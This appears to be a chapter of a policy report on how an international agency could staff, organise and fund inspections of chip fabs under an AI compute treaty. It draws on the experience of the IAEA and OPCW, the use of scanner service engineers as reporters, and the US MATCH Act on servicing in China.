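Confidentiality rules may not reassure a company whose main asset is its know-how. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and their duty not to disclose confidential information has no end date. The director-general must investigate alleged breaches and can discipline staff or, in serious cases, waive their immunity. But the OPCW accepts no liability for a breach by its staff. If an agency with the same rule employed someone who leaked a process worth billions, the chipmaker would have no claim against the agency.

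Known breaches have concerned politics more than industry. In 2018, the Dutch government said it had caught Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. In 2020, an OPCW inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality about its investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria. Neither case involved a company's trade secrets, but a company might never find out that a rival had learned its secrets from an inspector.

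Hacking remains a risk. OPCW (2025) reported many sophisticated attacks aimed at its staff in 2024. It also recorded ten errors by member states in handling confidential information, down from 25 the year before. After an intrusion at its headquarters in 2021, the OPCW began strengthening the building, and the remaining work will cost €6 million. An agency with live production data from 100 advanced fabs would be a more valuable target.

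Operators would also object to inspectors from their rivals' countries. TSMC might refuse to let a Chinese engineer study its fabs, and SMIC might refuse an American. States can already reject individual OPCW inspectors, and the United States has barred Cuban and Iranian nationals. In challenge inspections, nobody from the accusing or the inspected state may join the team. Similar exclusions at fabs would rule out many of the people who know how a fab works.

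### What operators could gain

Inspections can also become less burdensome when operators share more data. At Georges Besse II, Orano no longer has to hold cylinders for inspectors. Vial and colleagues report that Orano also no longer has to disconnect cylinders from the process for the annual inventory, because the data account for the uranium inside.

A similar exchange could be worth a lot to a fab. Suppose a treaty required a large fab to hold a week's output, about 23,000 wafers, until inspectors had cleared it. At €20,000 each, the wafers would be worth €460 million. At an 8 per cent cost of capital, holding that much stock would cost the company €37 million a year, and customers would get every chip a week late. A secure data link and monitoring for 50 scanners would cost about €6 million to set up, provided the work took place during scheduled maintenance.

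The saving exists only if the treaty would otherwise impose a holding period, and wafers take so long to process that it probably wouldn't need one. Without a holding period, operators would choose between sharing data and accepting a few more visits, each costing perhaps $12,000 to $33,000 in staff time, and many might prefer the visits.

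## Who would do the inspecting

Graded inspection of the world's fabs would take about 200 inspectors. An agency that recruited and trained its own, as the IAEA and the OPCW do, might need three and a half years to reach that number. It could also use field service engineers, whom scanner makers employ to install, maintain and repair machines in customers' fabs. Having these engineers confirm where each machine is could save about a fifth of the inspection days, though checking their reports would use up most of the money saved. A bill before the US Congress could end much of the servicing in China, where those reports would be most useful.

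### How inspectorates hire

The IAEA's statute requires it to recruit first for competence and integrity, and then from as many countries as it can. The OPCW has a similar rule and may hire only citizens of member states. Both follow the United Nations pay scale, which sets salaries by grade, regardless of what a specialist could earn elsewhere. New inspectors take an introductory course lasting several months and then work beside experienced colleagues.

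Suppose a compute agency needs a year to hire its first 40 inspectors and six months to train them, and another 40 finish training every six months after that. It would have 80 inspectors after two years, enough for the EUV sites, and 200 after three and a half. It would need 200 if each inspector spent 52 calendar-days a year in the field, as at the IAEA. At the OPCW's average of 35 calendar-days, it would need 300, which would take five years.

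Few inspectors stay for a whole career. The OPCW normally limits service to seven years, and the IAEA has a similar limit with exceptions. Under a seven-year limit, an agency of 200 inspectors would have to replace about 29 a year, and a school that trains 80 a year could sustain an agency of at most 560. Treating every fab as an enrichment plant would take 1,240 inspectors, so about 177 would have to be trained each year.

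The seven-year limit keeps inspectors from growing too close to the plants they visit. But an inspector who has to leave will probably look for work in the chip industry, perhaps at a fab on the inspection list. A one- or two-year ban on joining an inspected company would help, though it would deter some applicants.

States can refuse inspectors too. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. Under the Additional Protocol, the inspector is instead accepted unless the state objects within three months. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. A compute agency would have fewer specialists, so each loss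 would matter more. Its treaty could let each state reject, say, a tenth of the inspectors without giving a reason, and require a vote of the agency's council for further rejections.

An agency short of chip engineers could borrow them from governments, but those governments might use the inspections to spy. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on borrowed staff. After reports that US intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop, the UN replaced it with a body that employed its inspectors directly.

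### Which tasks need a chip engineer

Most of the work follows a checklist. A trained generalist can read serial numbers, check seals, review camera images and compare a fab's declarations with its records. Process expertise matters when inspectors have to judge an explanation, for example when deciding whether a high rate of repeated exposures has an honest cause, or whether a machine that aligns layers better than its model should has been upgraded. Recognising a half-finished AI chip is harder than either of these judgements.

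Graded inspection uses 5,760 person-days of inspection (PDI) a year at EUV and immersion sites. If a third of those days require a process specialist, the agency needs about 55 specialists. If inspectors work in pairs that each include one specialist, it needs about 82. Legacy fabs need hardly any specialists, because inspectors there mostly count machines.

Eighty people is a small number compared with the more than 44,000 who work for ASML, but the agency would be recruiting in a tight market. ASML lists global talent shortages among the pressures on its hiring, and in 2025 it opened a technical training academy in Phoenix. In January 2026 it announced a net cut of about 1,700 jobs, but this will release few of the engineers who know how scanners behave in a fab. The cuts fall mainly on leadership roles in its technology and IT departments, while customer support should keep growing, according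 to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026).

Retired engineers may be a better source of inspectors. ASML's programme to keep its PAS 5500 machines running has to recover old documentation and reverse-engineer components, partly because people who knew the machines have retired. A seven-year limit would matter little to engineers at the end of their careers. The agency would still have to ask about their company shares and pensions.

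The IAEA's safeguards staff seem to cost an average of €141,000 each. Doubling that for 55 to 82 specialists would add €8 million to €12 million a year, or 4 to 6 per cent of the cost of graded inspection. The agency could afford this, but it would need a special grade outside the UN scale or short, well-paid contracts.

Export law could be more awkward. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML's advertisement for field engineers in China requires applicants to be legally authorised to see technology under US export controls. An inspector who opened a scanner or studied its logs might need the same authorisation. Unless the treaty gave all inspectors a general licence, a national export office could block an inspector whom every government had already accepted.

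### What service engineers see

ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of other chipmaking tools, keep full-time staff at fabs to calibrate machines, swap parts and prevent breakdowns, according to ChinaTalk. Fedasiuk and Torres write that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site in China. Both accounts could be true if resident engineers handle everyday faults and specialists come for the bigger jobs. In that case, someone working for the maker sees each immersion machine under contract at least twice a year.

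ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, or about €1.3 million for each machine in its installed base. Much of that revenue pays for parts and upgrades, but if an eighth to a quarter of it pays for field engineers, at €200,000 each, there are 5,000 to 10,000 of them. Even 5,000 is 25 times the number of inspectors that graded inspection needs.

These engineers also see more of a machine than an inspector would. They open its covers, and they need records of how it has been running to find a fault. ASML reports that its support engineers use AI to diagnose machines in the field and plan preventive maintenance. They can do some of this work remotely, so a maker may know a machine's condition without sending anyone.

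Orders for spare parts are a second source of evidence. The lasers used in immersion scanners wear out, and their suppliers include Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. A fab that reported light use but kept ordering new laser parts would have to explain why. Orders could also point to a machine that isn't on any list, though a state could avoid this by stockpiling parts or buying them from unauthorised dealers, who are common in the industry.

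### How much inspection they could replace

In the simplest arrangement, the engineer would fill in a short form during normal service, recording the machine's serial number, location and running-hours counter reading, and send it to the agency.

This would replace some of the counting. In graded inspection, counting takes at most about 25 PDI a year at each of the 20 EUV sites, 10 at each of the 80 immersion sites and 3 at each of the 450 legacy fabs, or 2,650 PDI in all. Suppose the makers' engineers cover 70 per cent of the machines, because some owners maintain old tools themselves, and inspectors recheck a fifth of what the engineers report:

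**days replaced = counting days × share of machines covered × (1 − share rechecked)**

2,650 × 70% × 80% = 1,484 PDI

That is 21 per cent of the 7,110 PDI in graded inspection, or the work of about 42 inspectors. Under the plan with shared data and random visits, only about 540 PDI go to separate counts, so the engineers would replace about 300 PDI, or 8 per cent of that plan's total. Both figures are probably too high, because a legacy fab may own machines from three makers. If one maker doesn't take part, an inspector has to visit anyway and can count all the machines on the same visit.

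The running-hours counter would replace very little of the inspection work. It could show that a scanner had run longer than the fab's declared output explains, a useful check on the fab's own exposure logs. But it could not show whether the scanner was making phone processors or AI chips, because the running hours would be the same for both.

The agency would save €8.9 million a year, at €6,000 in wages and travel for each PDI avoided. If the engineers spent two hours a year on the form for each of ASML's 6,360 machines, their time would cost €1.9 million at €150 an hour. The net saving of €7 million is less than 4 per cent of the cost of graded inspection.

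A better reason to use the engineers is that they would see the fabs more often. Under the random-visit plan, inspectors would visit only 20 of the 450 legacy fabs a year, so each fab would get a visit about once every 22 years on average. An engineer who came even once a year would be far more likely to notice an immersion scanner hidden among old steppers.

### Why the reports would need checking

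A service engineer's employer depends on the fab's business and would not welcome a report that got a large customer into trouble. The form should therefore ask only for facts, not for an opinion on whether the customer is complying, and it should go straight to the agency. Rechecking a fifth of the machines would give the maker a reason to report accurately. This would take about 370 PDI, or €2.2 million, which the saving above already allows for.

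Pressure from the host government is harder to deal with. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China locally. Makers also often use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. An engineer with a family in Shanghai can't reasonably be expected to defy the Chinese government over a serial number, and an American engineer in Arizona could face pressure from Washington. Inspectors could join some services unannounced. Joining a tenth of the half-yearly services on all 2,050 EUV and immersion machines would take about 410 PDI and cost €2.5 million a year. Joining all of them would cost €25 million a year and need 117 more inspectors, and the agency would then have little reason to leave the counting to engineers.

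Signed logs would require less of the engineers. A sealed chip in the scanner would add a cryptographic signature to each counter reading, and changing the number later would invalidate the signature. Fitting all the EUV and immersion machines would cost about €4 million a year, assuming a price of €10,000 per machine spread over ten years, plus a tenth of that price in yearly upkeep. However, a signature doesn't prove where the machine is, and a state that holds the scanner could try to extract the key or feed the chip false readings.

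| Weakness | Remedy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| The maker wants to keep its customer | Inspectors recheck a fifth of the machines | €2.2 million, already deducted |
| The host state puts pressure on engineers | Inspectors join a tenth of major services | €2.5 million |
| Someone alters the counter readings | Signed logs on EUV and immersion machines | €4.1 million |
| Export controls stop service in China | Inspectors take back the counting there | €2.4 million |
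| Chinese-made scanners have no foreign engineers | Inspect the main Chinese maker | €3.1 million |
| The fab suspects spying | A fixed form, with copies to the fab and the state | Very little |

Joint services and signed logs together would cost €6.6 million, nearly the whole net saving.

A scheme that relied on ASML, Nikon and Canon would not cover Chinese-made scanners. A treaty could require Chinese makers to send the same forms, but the maker, the fab and the engineer would all be under one government. So the agency would have to inspect the factory that builds the machines, which it needs to do anyway, and track each machine to its fab.

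Suspicion of spying could end the arrangement. Fabs let service engineers near their most valuable machines to keep production going. If a fab saw the engineers as informers, it could restrict what they touch or train its own staff to replace them. A host government might prosecute them. Giving the fab and the government a copy of every form would show that it contains three facts and no process secrets. This would prevent the engineers from reporting anything discreetly, but discreet reports would make them look like spies. States would also have to agree to the scheme in the treaty, because makers normally promise their customers confidentiality.

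### The proposals to stop servicing in China

A treaty would benefit from having service engineers in Chinese fabs, but many in Washington want to remove them. The United States already bars the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing China's advanced fabs, though Dutch and Japanese companies can still service them. In April 2026, members of both houses of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close that gap. Asia Times described the original proposal as a blanket ban on selling or servicing critical tools in countries of concern, except in fabs controlled by the United States or its allies.

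The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). A substitute text from that week, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would require a licence for servicing instead of banning it. It would exempt existing fabs whose owners are headquartered outside the countries of concern. Allies would have 240 days to adopt equivalent controls, although press accounts give 150. After that, the United States would impose its own controls on foreign machines that contain American technology.

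The substitute defines servicing broadly, covering both remote and on-site work and including testing, diagnosis, software updates, training and process adjustments. An engineer who connected to a scanner only to read its counter might therefore need a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes that loosening the controls would take another act of Congress. But the substitute would expire after five years, so a treaty that took that long to negotiate might come into force after the restrictions had lapsed.

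The bill has not passed. In August, Dutch media reported that the US government was preparing to press the Netherlands for a near-total ban, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). The Dutch government rejected the bill in November as an intrusion on its right to set its own export policy. By early December its supporters had tied it to the annual US defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego thought it needed changes and might be delayed until the next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

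ASML has a lot to lose from a full servicing ban. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) quotes ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, as warning that such a ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. That would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, more than half of what ASML earns from service and upgrades worldwide. China provides at most about a third of ASML's revenue, so the estimate probably includes lost sales of new machines.

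The harm a ban would do to Chinese fabs is less certain. The same IO+ article says their yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, and ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines could stop working within a year. But ChinaTalk doubts that production would halt, because ASML's Chinese engineers could go to work for the fabs at higher pay. Parts would be the bigger problem. Beijing RSLaser might replace some of the light sources, but nobody seems to know how long Chinese suppliers could keep an ASML scanner running.

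If the ban worked, hundreds of immersion scanners would gradually stop, and treaty inspectors would have fewer working machines to monitor. If Chinese engineers kept the scanners running, the machines would still print AI chips, but ASML would no longer know where they were, which parts they used or how they had been modified. Fedasiuk and Torres want to cut off service for the DUV machines best suited to advanced chips, which are also the ones an agency would most want to watch.

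The agency could take back the counting at little cost. If a third of the immersion sites and legacy fabs are in China, inspectors would need about 400 more PDI a year, at €2.4 million. Losing regular contact with the machines would be more serious, and a later treaty might not be able to restore it. After several years without ASML, a Chinese fab could have its own technicians and parts suppliers, and little reason to let ASML back in.

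The Netherlands or the United States could instead license ASML to service scanners on condition that it confirm each one's identity, location and running hours at every service. The Dutch government already prefers to decide case by case, and the House substitute provides for licences. Fabs that refused would lose their maintenance, which would take effect as a penalty within months and need no vote in the UN Security Council. But if the reports went to The Hague or Washington, China would have good reason to call the engineers spies. It could also penalise ASML under its blocking rules, which are meant to counter foreign sanctions. China would be more likely to accept the same condition in a treaty that sent the reports to an agency where it had a vote and applied the same rule to fabs in Arizona and Taiwan.

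## Who would pay, and what the IAEA's finances teach

Inspecting the world's fabs would cost about €185 million a year, which is little compared with what the chip industry earns, but a compute agency would still need funders who pay on time. The IAEA and the OPCW both ran short of cash in 2026 because large members held back their dues. Annual fees that governments collect from their fabs would probably be a better main source of income than dues or a levy on sales. The agency would need a reserve of about six months' spending whichever source it used.

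### Four decades of tight budgets

IAEA member states must pay for the agency's regular budget under an agreed scale. The Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors, has worked since the 1960s to hold down the costs of UN organisations. According to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), the group began to impose "zero real growth" in the 1980s. Under that policy, which reached the IAEA in 1985, a budget rises only with prices. The group later moved to "zero nominal growth", which keeps the budget at the same cash amount, so inflation reduces what it buys.

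Members have made exceptions. In 2003 they agreed to a phased budget increase, mostly for safeguards, and they revised the 2023 budget to offset part of that year's high inflation.

They made no exception for 2026. The IAEA had proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, but its members would accept only zero nominal growth. The regular budget therefore stayed at €442.1 million, although the amount of nuclear material under safeguards had reached a record. The IAEA puts the reduction at 3.8 per cent a year, or €51.0 million over the two years, which follows from compounding:

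2026: €442.1 million × 0.038 = €16.8 million

2027: €442.1 million × (1.038² − 1) = €34.2 million

The second year's loss is twice the first year's because the budget is never raised to make up for earlier inflation. Verification receives 39 per cent of the operating budget. If it took the same share of the 2027 loss, it would have €13 million less to spend. At the safeguards department's average cost per calendar-day in the field, that would pay for about 1,100 days, or 8 per cent of the total.

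A frozen budget would hurt a compute agency more than the IAEA, because the agency's workload could grow faster. After three years of 3 per cent inflation, €185 million would buy what €169 million buys today. Over a similar period, ASML's expansion plans could raise the cost of graded inspection to about €225 million, so the agency could afford only three-quarters of the work.

### The cash shortages of 2026

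Governments can also approve a budget and then pay late. The IAEA had a cash shortage in 2023 that eased the following year. By November 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, was again warning of a "serious liquidity situation", according to an EU (2025) statement to the IAEA's Board. All EU members had paid in full.

IAEA members still owed €124.2 million in May 2026, nearly a third of what the agency had asked them to pay for 2025 and enough to fund its regular budget for more than three months. The EU (2026) called the increase in unpaid contributions unprecedented. The IAEA had spent 99.8 per cent of its 2025 budget, so it had little left over to fill the gap.

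In June, Grossi told the Board that the money would last only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid, according to an EU (2026) statement at the same meeting. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the budget, or about €200 million. Pearls and Irritations reports that both have increasingly paid late.

The IAEA stayed open past August. Its members met in Vienna in September with the crisis unresolved, and its inspectors kept working. Enough money must have arrived, but it is unclear who paid.

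The OPCW's shortage was worse, at a quarter of its €83 million budget. Deutsch attributed it largely to the United States and reported that the OPCW might have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. A month earlier, ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian agency's summary of a Washington Post story, reported that the United States had paid only about a fifth of its dues for the year. The summary gives those dues as about $90 million, which must be a mistake, because that is roughly the OPCW's whole budget. The US share is about 22 per cent, or €18 million, so the unpaid four-fifths would be nearly €15 million, or about 70 per cent of the shortfall.

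### What voluntary money pays for

The IAEA depends on donors for much of the work its regular budget doesn't cover. For 2026 it lists €436.1 million of operating activities that it can pay for and €159.4 million without regular funding, so donors would have to cover more than a quarter of the planned work.

Investment depends even more on donors. The regular budget provides €6.0 million for buildings and major equipment in 2026, while another €28.2 million of planned investment has no funding. A compute agency with similar finances might never build the monitoring system for advanced fabs, which would cost about €200 million to set up.

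One reason for the IAEA to keep voluntary money away from most inspections is that a government that paid for an inspection might seem to have bought the result. Pearls and Irritations warns that voluntary funding can make an agency less neutral and give donors too much influence over its priorities. However, donors paid for much of the extra monitoring in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. An EU (2026) statement on the IAEA's 2027 budget also complained that the agency's work on nuclear security, which helps states protect material from theft, relies too heavily on donors.

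The United States pays the most in dues to the IAEA and is also a major donor. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a US budget record, includes $95 million for the IAEA, about half the cost of the operating activities that have no regular funding. The record shows only permission to spend the money, so the IAEA may not have received it.

A chip treaty could let donors pay for laboratories, training and instruments but forbid them to pay for inspections of particular countries. It should also keep donors from choosing the instruments, because China would be unlikely to want its fabs monitored by sensors that the United States had selected and paid for.

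### Economies and lost assurance

Tight budgets have encouraged the IAEA to use more remote monitoring, visit trusted states less and borrow staff for its Iran office. Some of these changes were real savings, such as replacing monthly visits at Georges Besse II with continuous data. A saving is real if inspectors still have the same chance of catching the same violation. Such savings are hard to find quickly. The IAEA identified €4.4 million of efficiencies for 2026 and 2027, less than a tenth of what it lost to the budget freeze.

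A count of yearly inspection days does not show whether a drop came from better instruments or from lost access. In February 2026, the IAEA (2026) stopped all field verification in Iran because of the military conflict, and by June it had resumed inspections only at the Bushehr power plant. It had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since the attacks of June 2025. Grossi said in November that Bushehr was still the only exception, according to Azernews' *Grossi* (2026). War caused this gap, and more money would not have closed it.

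For fabs, the sampling formulas show how much assurance a cut would cost. Suppose the agency made a quarter fewer random visits than in the graded scheme:

| Site | Planned visits a year | Chance of detection | Visits after the cut | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13 | 90% | 10 | 83% |
| Immersion | 4 | 51% | 3 | 42% |
| Legacy | 20 of 450 fabs | 20% | 15 of 450 fabs | 16% |

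This would save only about €3.4 million, or 2 to 3 per cent of the agency's budget. The cancelled visits add up to 570 person-days of inspection (PDI), each costing €6,000 in wages and travel.

An agency that lost a quarter of its income, as the OPCW did, could not cover the loss even by cancelling every inspection. Graded inspection takes 7,110 PDI a year, and cancelling all of it would save about €43 million, while a quarter of the €185 million budget is €46 million. The agency would have to dismiss headquarters staff as well, or stop paying its bills. A cash shortage can therefore stop an inspectorate altogether, even when its budget would be enough if everyone paid on time.

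### Assessed dues

If the assessed contributions in the MIRI draft treaty followed a scale like the IAEA's, the United States would owe about 25 per cent and China about 20 per cent. If the agency cost €200 million, the United States would owe about €50 million and China about €40 million.

Dues do not fall when chip sales do, and they cost poor countries almost nothing. At the UN's minimum rate of 0.001 per cent, a country would owe €2,000 a year. But dues based on national income do not depend on where the fabs are. Taiwan has most of TSMC's advanced fabs, but it would owe nothing if the scheme copied the UN's or the IAEA's scale, because it belongs to neither.

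The main weakness is that dues give power to the largest payers. *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*, by Amiri and Lee (2026), describes how the US government demanded sweeping reforms at the United Nations in exchange for its continued support, while its unpaid dues reached about $5 billion. In August the government told Congress it would pay $850 million.

A strong interest in an agency's work does not guarantee payment either. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department had identified two leading nonproliferation agencies as directly advancing US national security. Both still faced limits on their funding. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

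The largest payers under a chip treaty would also own many of the fabs, so a government unhappy with an inspection would be more tempted to delay its next payment than it would be at the IAEA.

The IAEA's only penalty for non-payment is the loss of voting rights once a member is more than two years in arrears. Pearls and Irritations says this has been enough to prevent prolonged default. But it does not prevent shorter delays. The United States could withhold nearly €100 million from a compute agency with the same rule before losing its vote.

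A chip treaty could impose a stronger penalty. For example, the agency could suspend the MIRI draft's presumption of approval for AI chip sales when a member is in arrears. But the United States and China would have to agree to a penalty that would mostly threaten them.

### Fees from the fabs

National regulators often charge the companies they inspect. US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses. Operators pay more than $5 million a year for each power reactor, plus hourly charges for some work. Britain set up its own safeguards system when it left Euratom, and regulations from 2021 let its nuclear regulator charge operators for safeguards work.

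Charging the inspected party is rarer in international inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a state that owns chemical weapons pay for verifying their destruction, unless the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) decides otherwise. The OPCW's common budget pays for routine inspections of industry. Slow reimbursements from the states it charged contributed to a financial crisis at the OPCW around 2001.

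Under graded inspection, a fee that covered the full cost of €26,000 per PDI would be:

| Site | PDI a year | Yearly fee per site | Total from all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 120 | €3.1 million | €62 million |
| Immersion | 42 | €1.1 million | €87 million |
| Legacy | 3 | €78,000 | €35 million |

The EUV fee is small relative to its payers' revenue. A fab that finishes 3,500 wafers a day and sells them at €20,000 each would earn it in about an hour. A university with one old stepper might struggle to pay €78,000, but exempting 100 such sites would cost the agency only €7.8 million a year.

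Fees should be fairly stable, even in a recession, because they depend on machines already installed, which owners keep for decades. But if fabs closed permanently, the remaining ones would have to cover their share of the agency's fixed costs. US reactor owners worried about this as plants shut down, and in 2019 Congress capped their annual fees.

Fabs also shouldn't be able to choose their inspectors or negotiate the price. Governments could collect the fees under a published schedule and pass them on, so that fabs wouldn't pay inspectors directly, but governments could then withhold the money. If a third of the immersion sites and legacy fabs are in China, and none of the EUV sites, Chinese fabs would owe about €41 million, or 22 per cent of the total. That is about the same as China's share of assessed dues.

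Fees are easier to enforce, because a penalty can apply to one fab at a time. The countries that make scanners could require proof of payment before licensing parts or maintenance. A fab with €3 billion of EUV machines would not risk losing maintenance to avoid a €3 million fee. The threat of losing parts and maintenance would be weaker in China, where fabs may come to rely on Chinese machines and parts, particularly if the United States ends foreign servicing.

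If fees paid for everything, countries without fabs would pay nothing, even though the treaty is meant to protect them too and they would probably want votes on how the agency is run. Small dues from every member could pay for the governing council and the secretariat, and fees could pay for the rest.

### Levies on scanners or chips

A levy would be a percentage of sales. International bodies have raised money through similar levies. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, taxed coal and steel production, normally at no more than 1 per cent. The international funds that compensate victims of tanker oil spills collect money from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea.

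ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, including service, so a €200 million agency would need:

€200 million ÷ €32,700 million = 0.6 per cent

AI chips bring in much more. Nvidia's data centre business alone, which includes networking equipment, had revenue of about $190 billion in the year to January 2026. That is €165 billion at $1.15 to the euro, and the agency would need 0.12 per cent of it. The last column of the table divides the cost by the 7.4 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia and Huawei in 2026.

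| Agency | Yearly cost (€ million) | Share of ASML sales | Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue | Per AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded inspection of EUV sites only | 62 | 0.19% | 0.04% | €8 |
| All fabs, low end of the range | 100 | 0.31% | 0.06% | €14 |
| All fabs, graded inspection | 185 | 0.57% | 0.11% | €25 |
| All fabs, with shared data and random visits | 133–204 | 0.41–0.62% | 0.08–0.12% | €18–28 |
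| All fabs, high end of the range | 430 | 1.3% | 0.26% | €58 |
| Every fab as an enrichment plant | 1,130 | 3.5% | 0.68% | €153 |

Buyers would hardly notice most of these rates. The most expensive plan would add €153 to a chip that sells for tens of thousands of euros.

The stability of a levy's income is a bigger problem than its size. ASML's sales fell from €3.8 billion in 2007 to €1.6 billion in 2009, so a fixed-percentage levy would have lost 58 per cent of its income in two years, while the machines already in fabs would still have needed inspecting. Income from a flat charge on each machine sold would also be unstable. ASML sold 27 per cent fewer lithography machines in 2025 than in 2023, even though its revenue grew.

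A levy on AI chips would also work against the treaty's purpose, because the agency would earn more if companies made more of the chips that the treaty is supposed to limit. Under the MIRI draft's fallback, a complete ban on new AI chips, the levy would raise nothing just when inspectors had to verify that no fab was making any.

The US government has already taken a share of some chip sales. In August 2025, Nvidia and the American chip designer AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. In December, President Trump said the government would allow sales of the more powerful H200 chip in return for a 25 per cent share.

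In January 2026 the government found a firmer legal basis in Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. It used Section 232 to impose a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. The chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China, so the tariff applies to them as imports.

A 25 per cent charge could fund a €200 million agency from €800 million of sales, or about 30,000 chips at €27,000 each. But the US tariff goes to the US Treasury and gives the US government a financial reason to approve more sales. The income also depends on the Chinese government, which discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips in 2025.

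Any international levy would have to rely on the governments where the sellers are based. That would concentrate the power to withhold money even more than dues do:

| Source of income | Government that could withhold the most | Share of the agency's income |
|---|---|---|
| Dues on the IAEA's scale | United States | About 25% |
| Fees from fabs | Probably China | About 22% |
| Levy on scanner sales | Netherlands | About 83% |
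| Levy on AI chip sales | United States | Most of it |

The Dutch government might be a more reliable payer than the US or Chinese government. But an agency that depended on one government for five-sixths of its income would struggle to look neutral, especially while the United States was pressing that government to restrict ASML's sales to China. A levy would be better suited to a one-off cost, such as installing monitors in new scanners, because a slump in sales would reduce both the levy's income and the number of monitors needed.

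### A reserve and automatic indexing

The IAEA's reserve for late payments, the Working Capital Fund, has held about €15 million in recent years, enough to cover less than two weeks of the regular budget. The IAEA has proposed raising it to one-twelfth of the budget, or €37 million. The EU supported the proposal in its statement on the 2027 budget and expected to discuss the details in 2027. Even the larger fund would cover less than a third of the €124.2 million that members owed in May 2026.

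How large a reserve a compute agency needs depends on the shock it has to survive. For a €200 million agency:

| Event | Reserve needed (€ million) | Months of spending |
|---|---|---|
| One month without income | 17 | 1 |
| Members fall as far behind as the IAEA's | 56 | 3.4 |
| The United States and China pay no dues for a year | 90 | 5.4 |
| A levy falls as ASML's sales did in 2008 and 2009 | 160 | 9.6 |

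A reserve of €100 million would cover the first three. It would also cover two years of unpaid US dues, which is how long the United States could withhold them under the IAEA's rule before losing its vote. Members could build the reserve over five years by paying 10 per cent extra. If a member decided never to pay again, the reserve would only give the others time to renegotiate their shares before inspections stopped.

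The agency would need to keep any money it did not spend. Until June 2026, the United Nations had to credit unspent funds to its members even if they had never paid the money, according to UN News' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). A compute agency with that rule could owe refunds because its members had paid late. The treaty should let the agency put surpluses into its reserve until the reserve is full, and withdraw money only to cover late payments.

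Automatic indexing would deal with the slower damage from frozen budgets. The budget could follow both prices and the number of sites:

**budget = price index × €26,000 × (120 × EUV sites + 42 × immersion sites + 3 × legacy fabs)**

With a price index of 1 and site counts of 20, 80 and 450, this formula gives €185 million. If the number of EUV sites rose to 33, it would give €225 million without a new negotiation. Since staff account for about three-quarters of the IAEA's costs, the index should follow wages more closely than consumer prices.

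Governments would object that automatic increases remove the pressure to save money. To address this, a review every five years could cut the inspection days allowed for each type of site where instruments had replaced visits without lowering the chance of detection. Between reviews, the treaty could require a two-thirds vote to freeze the budget. At the IAEA, by contrast, members must agree to an increase, and they did not agree to let the 2026 budget rise with inflation.
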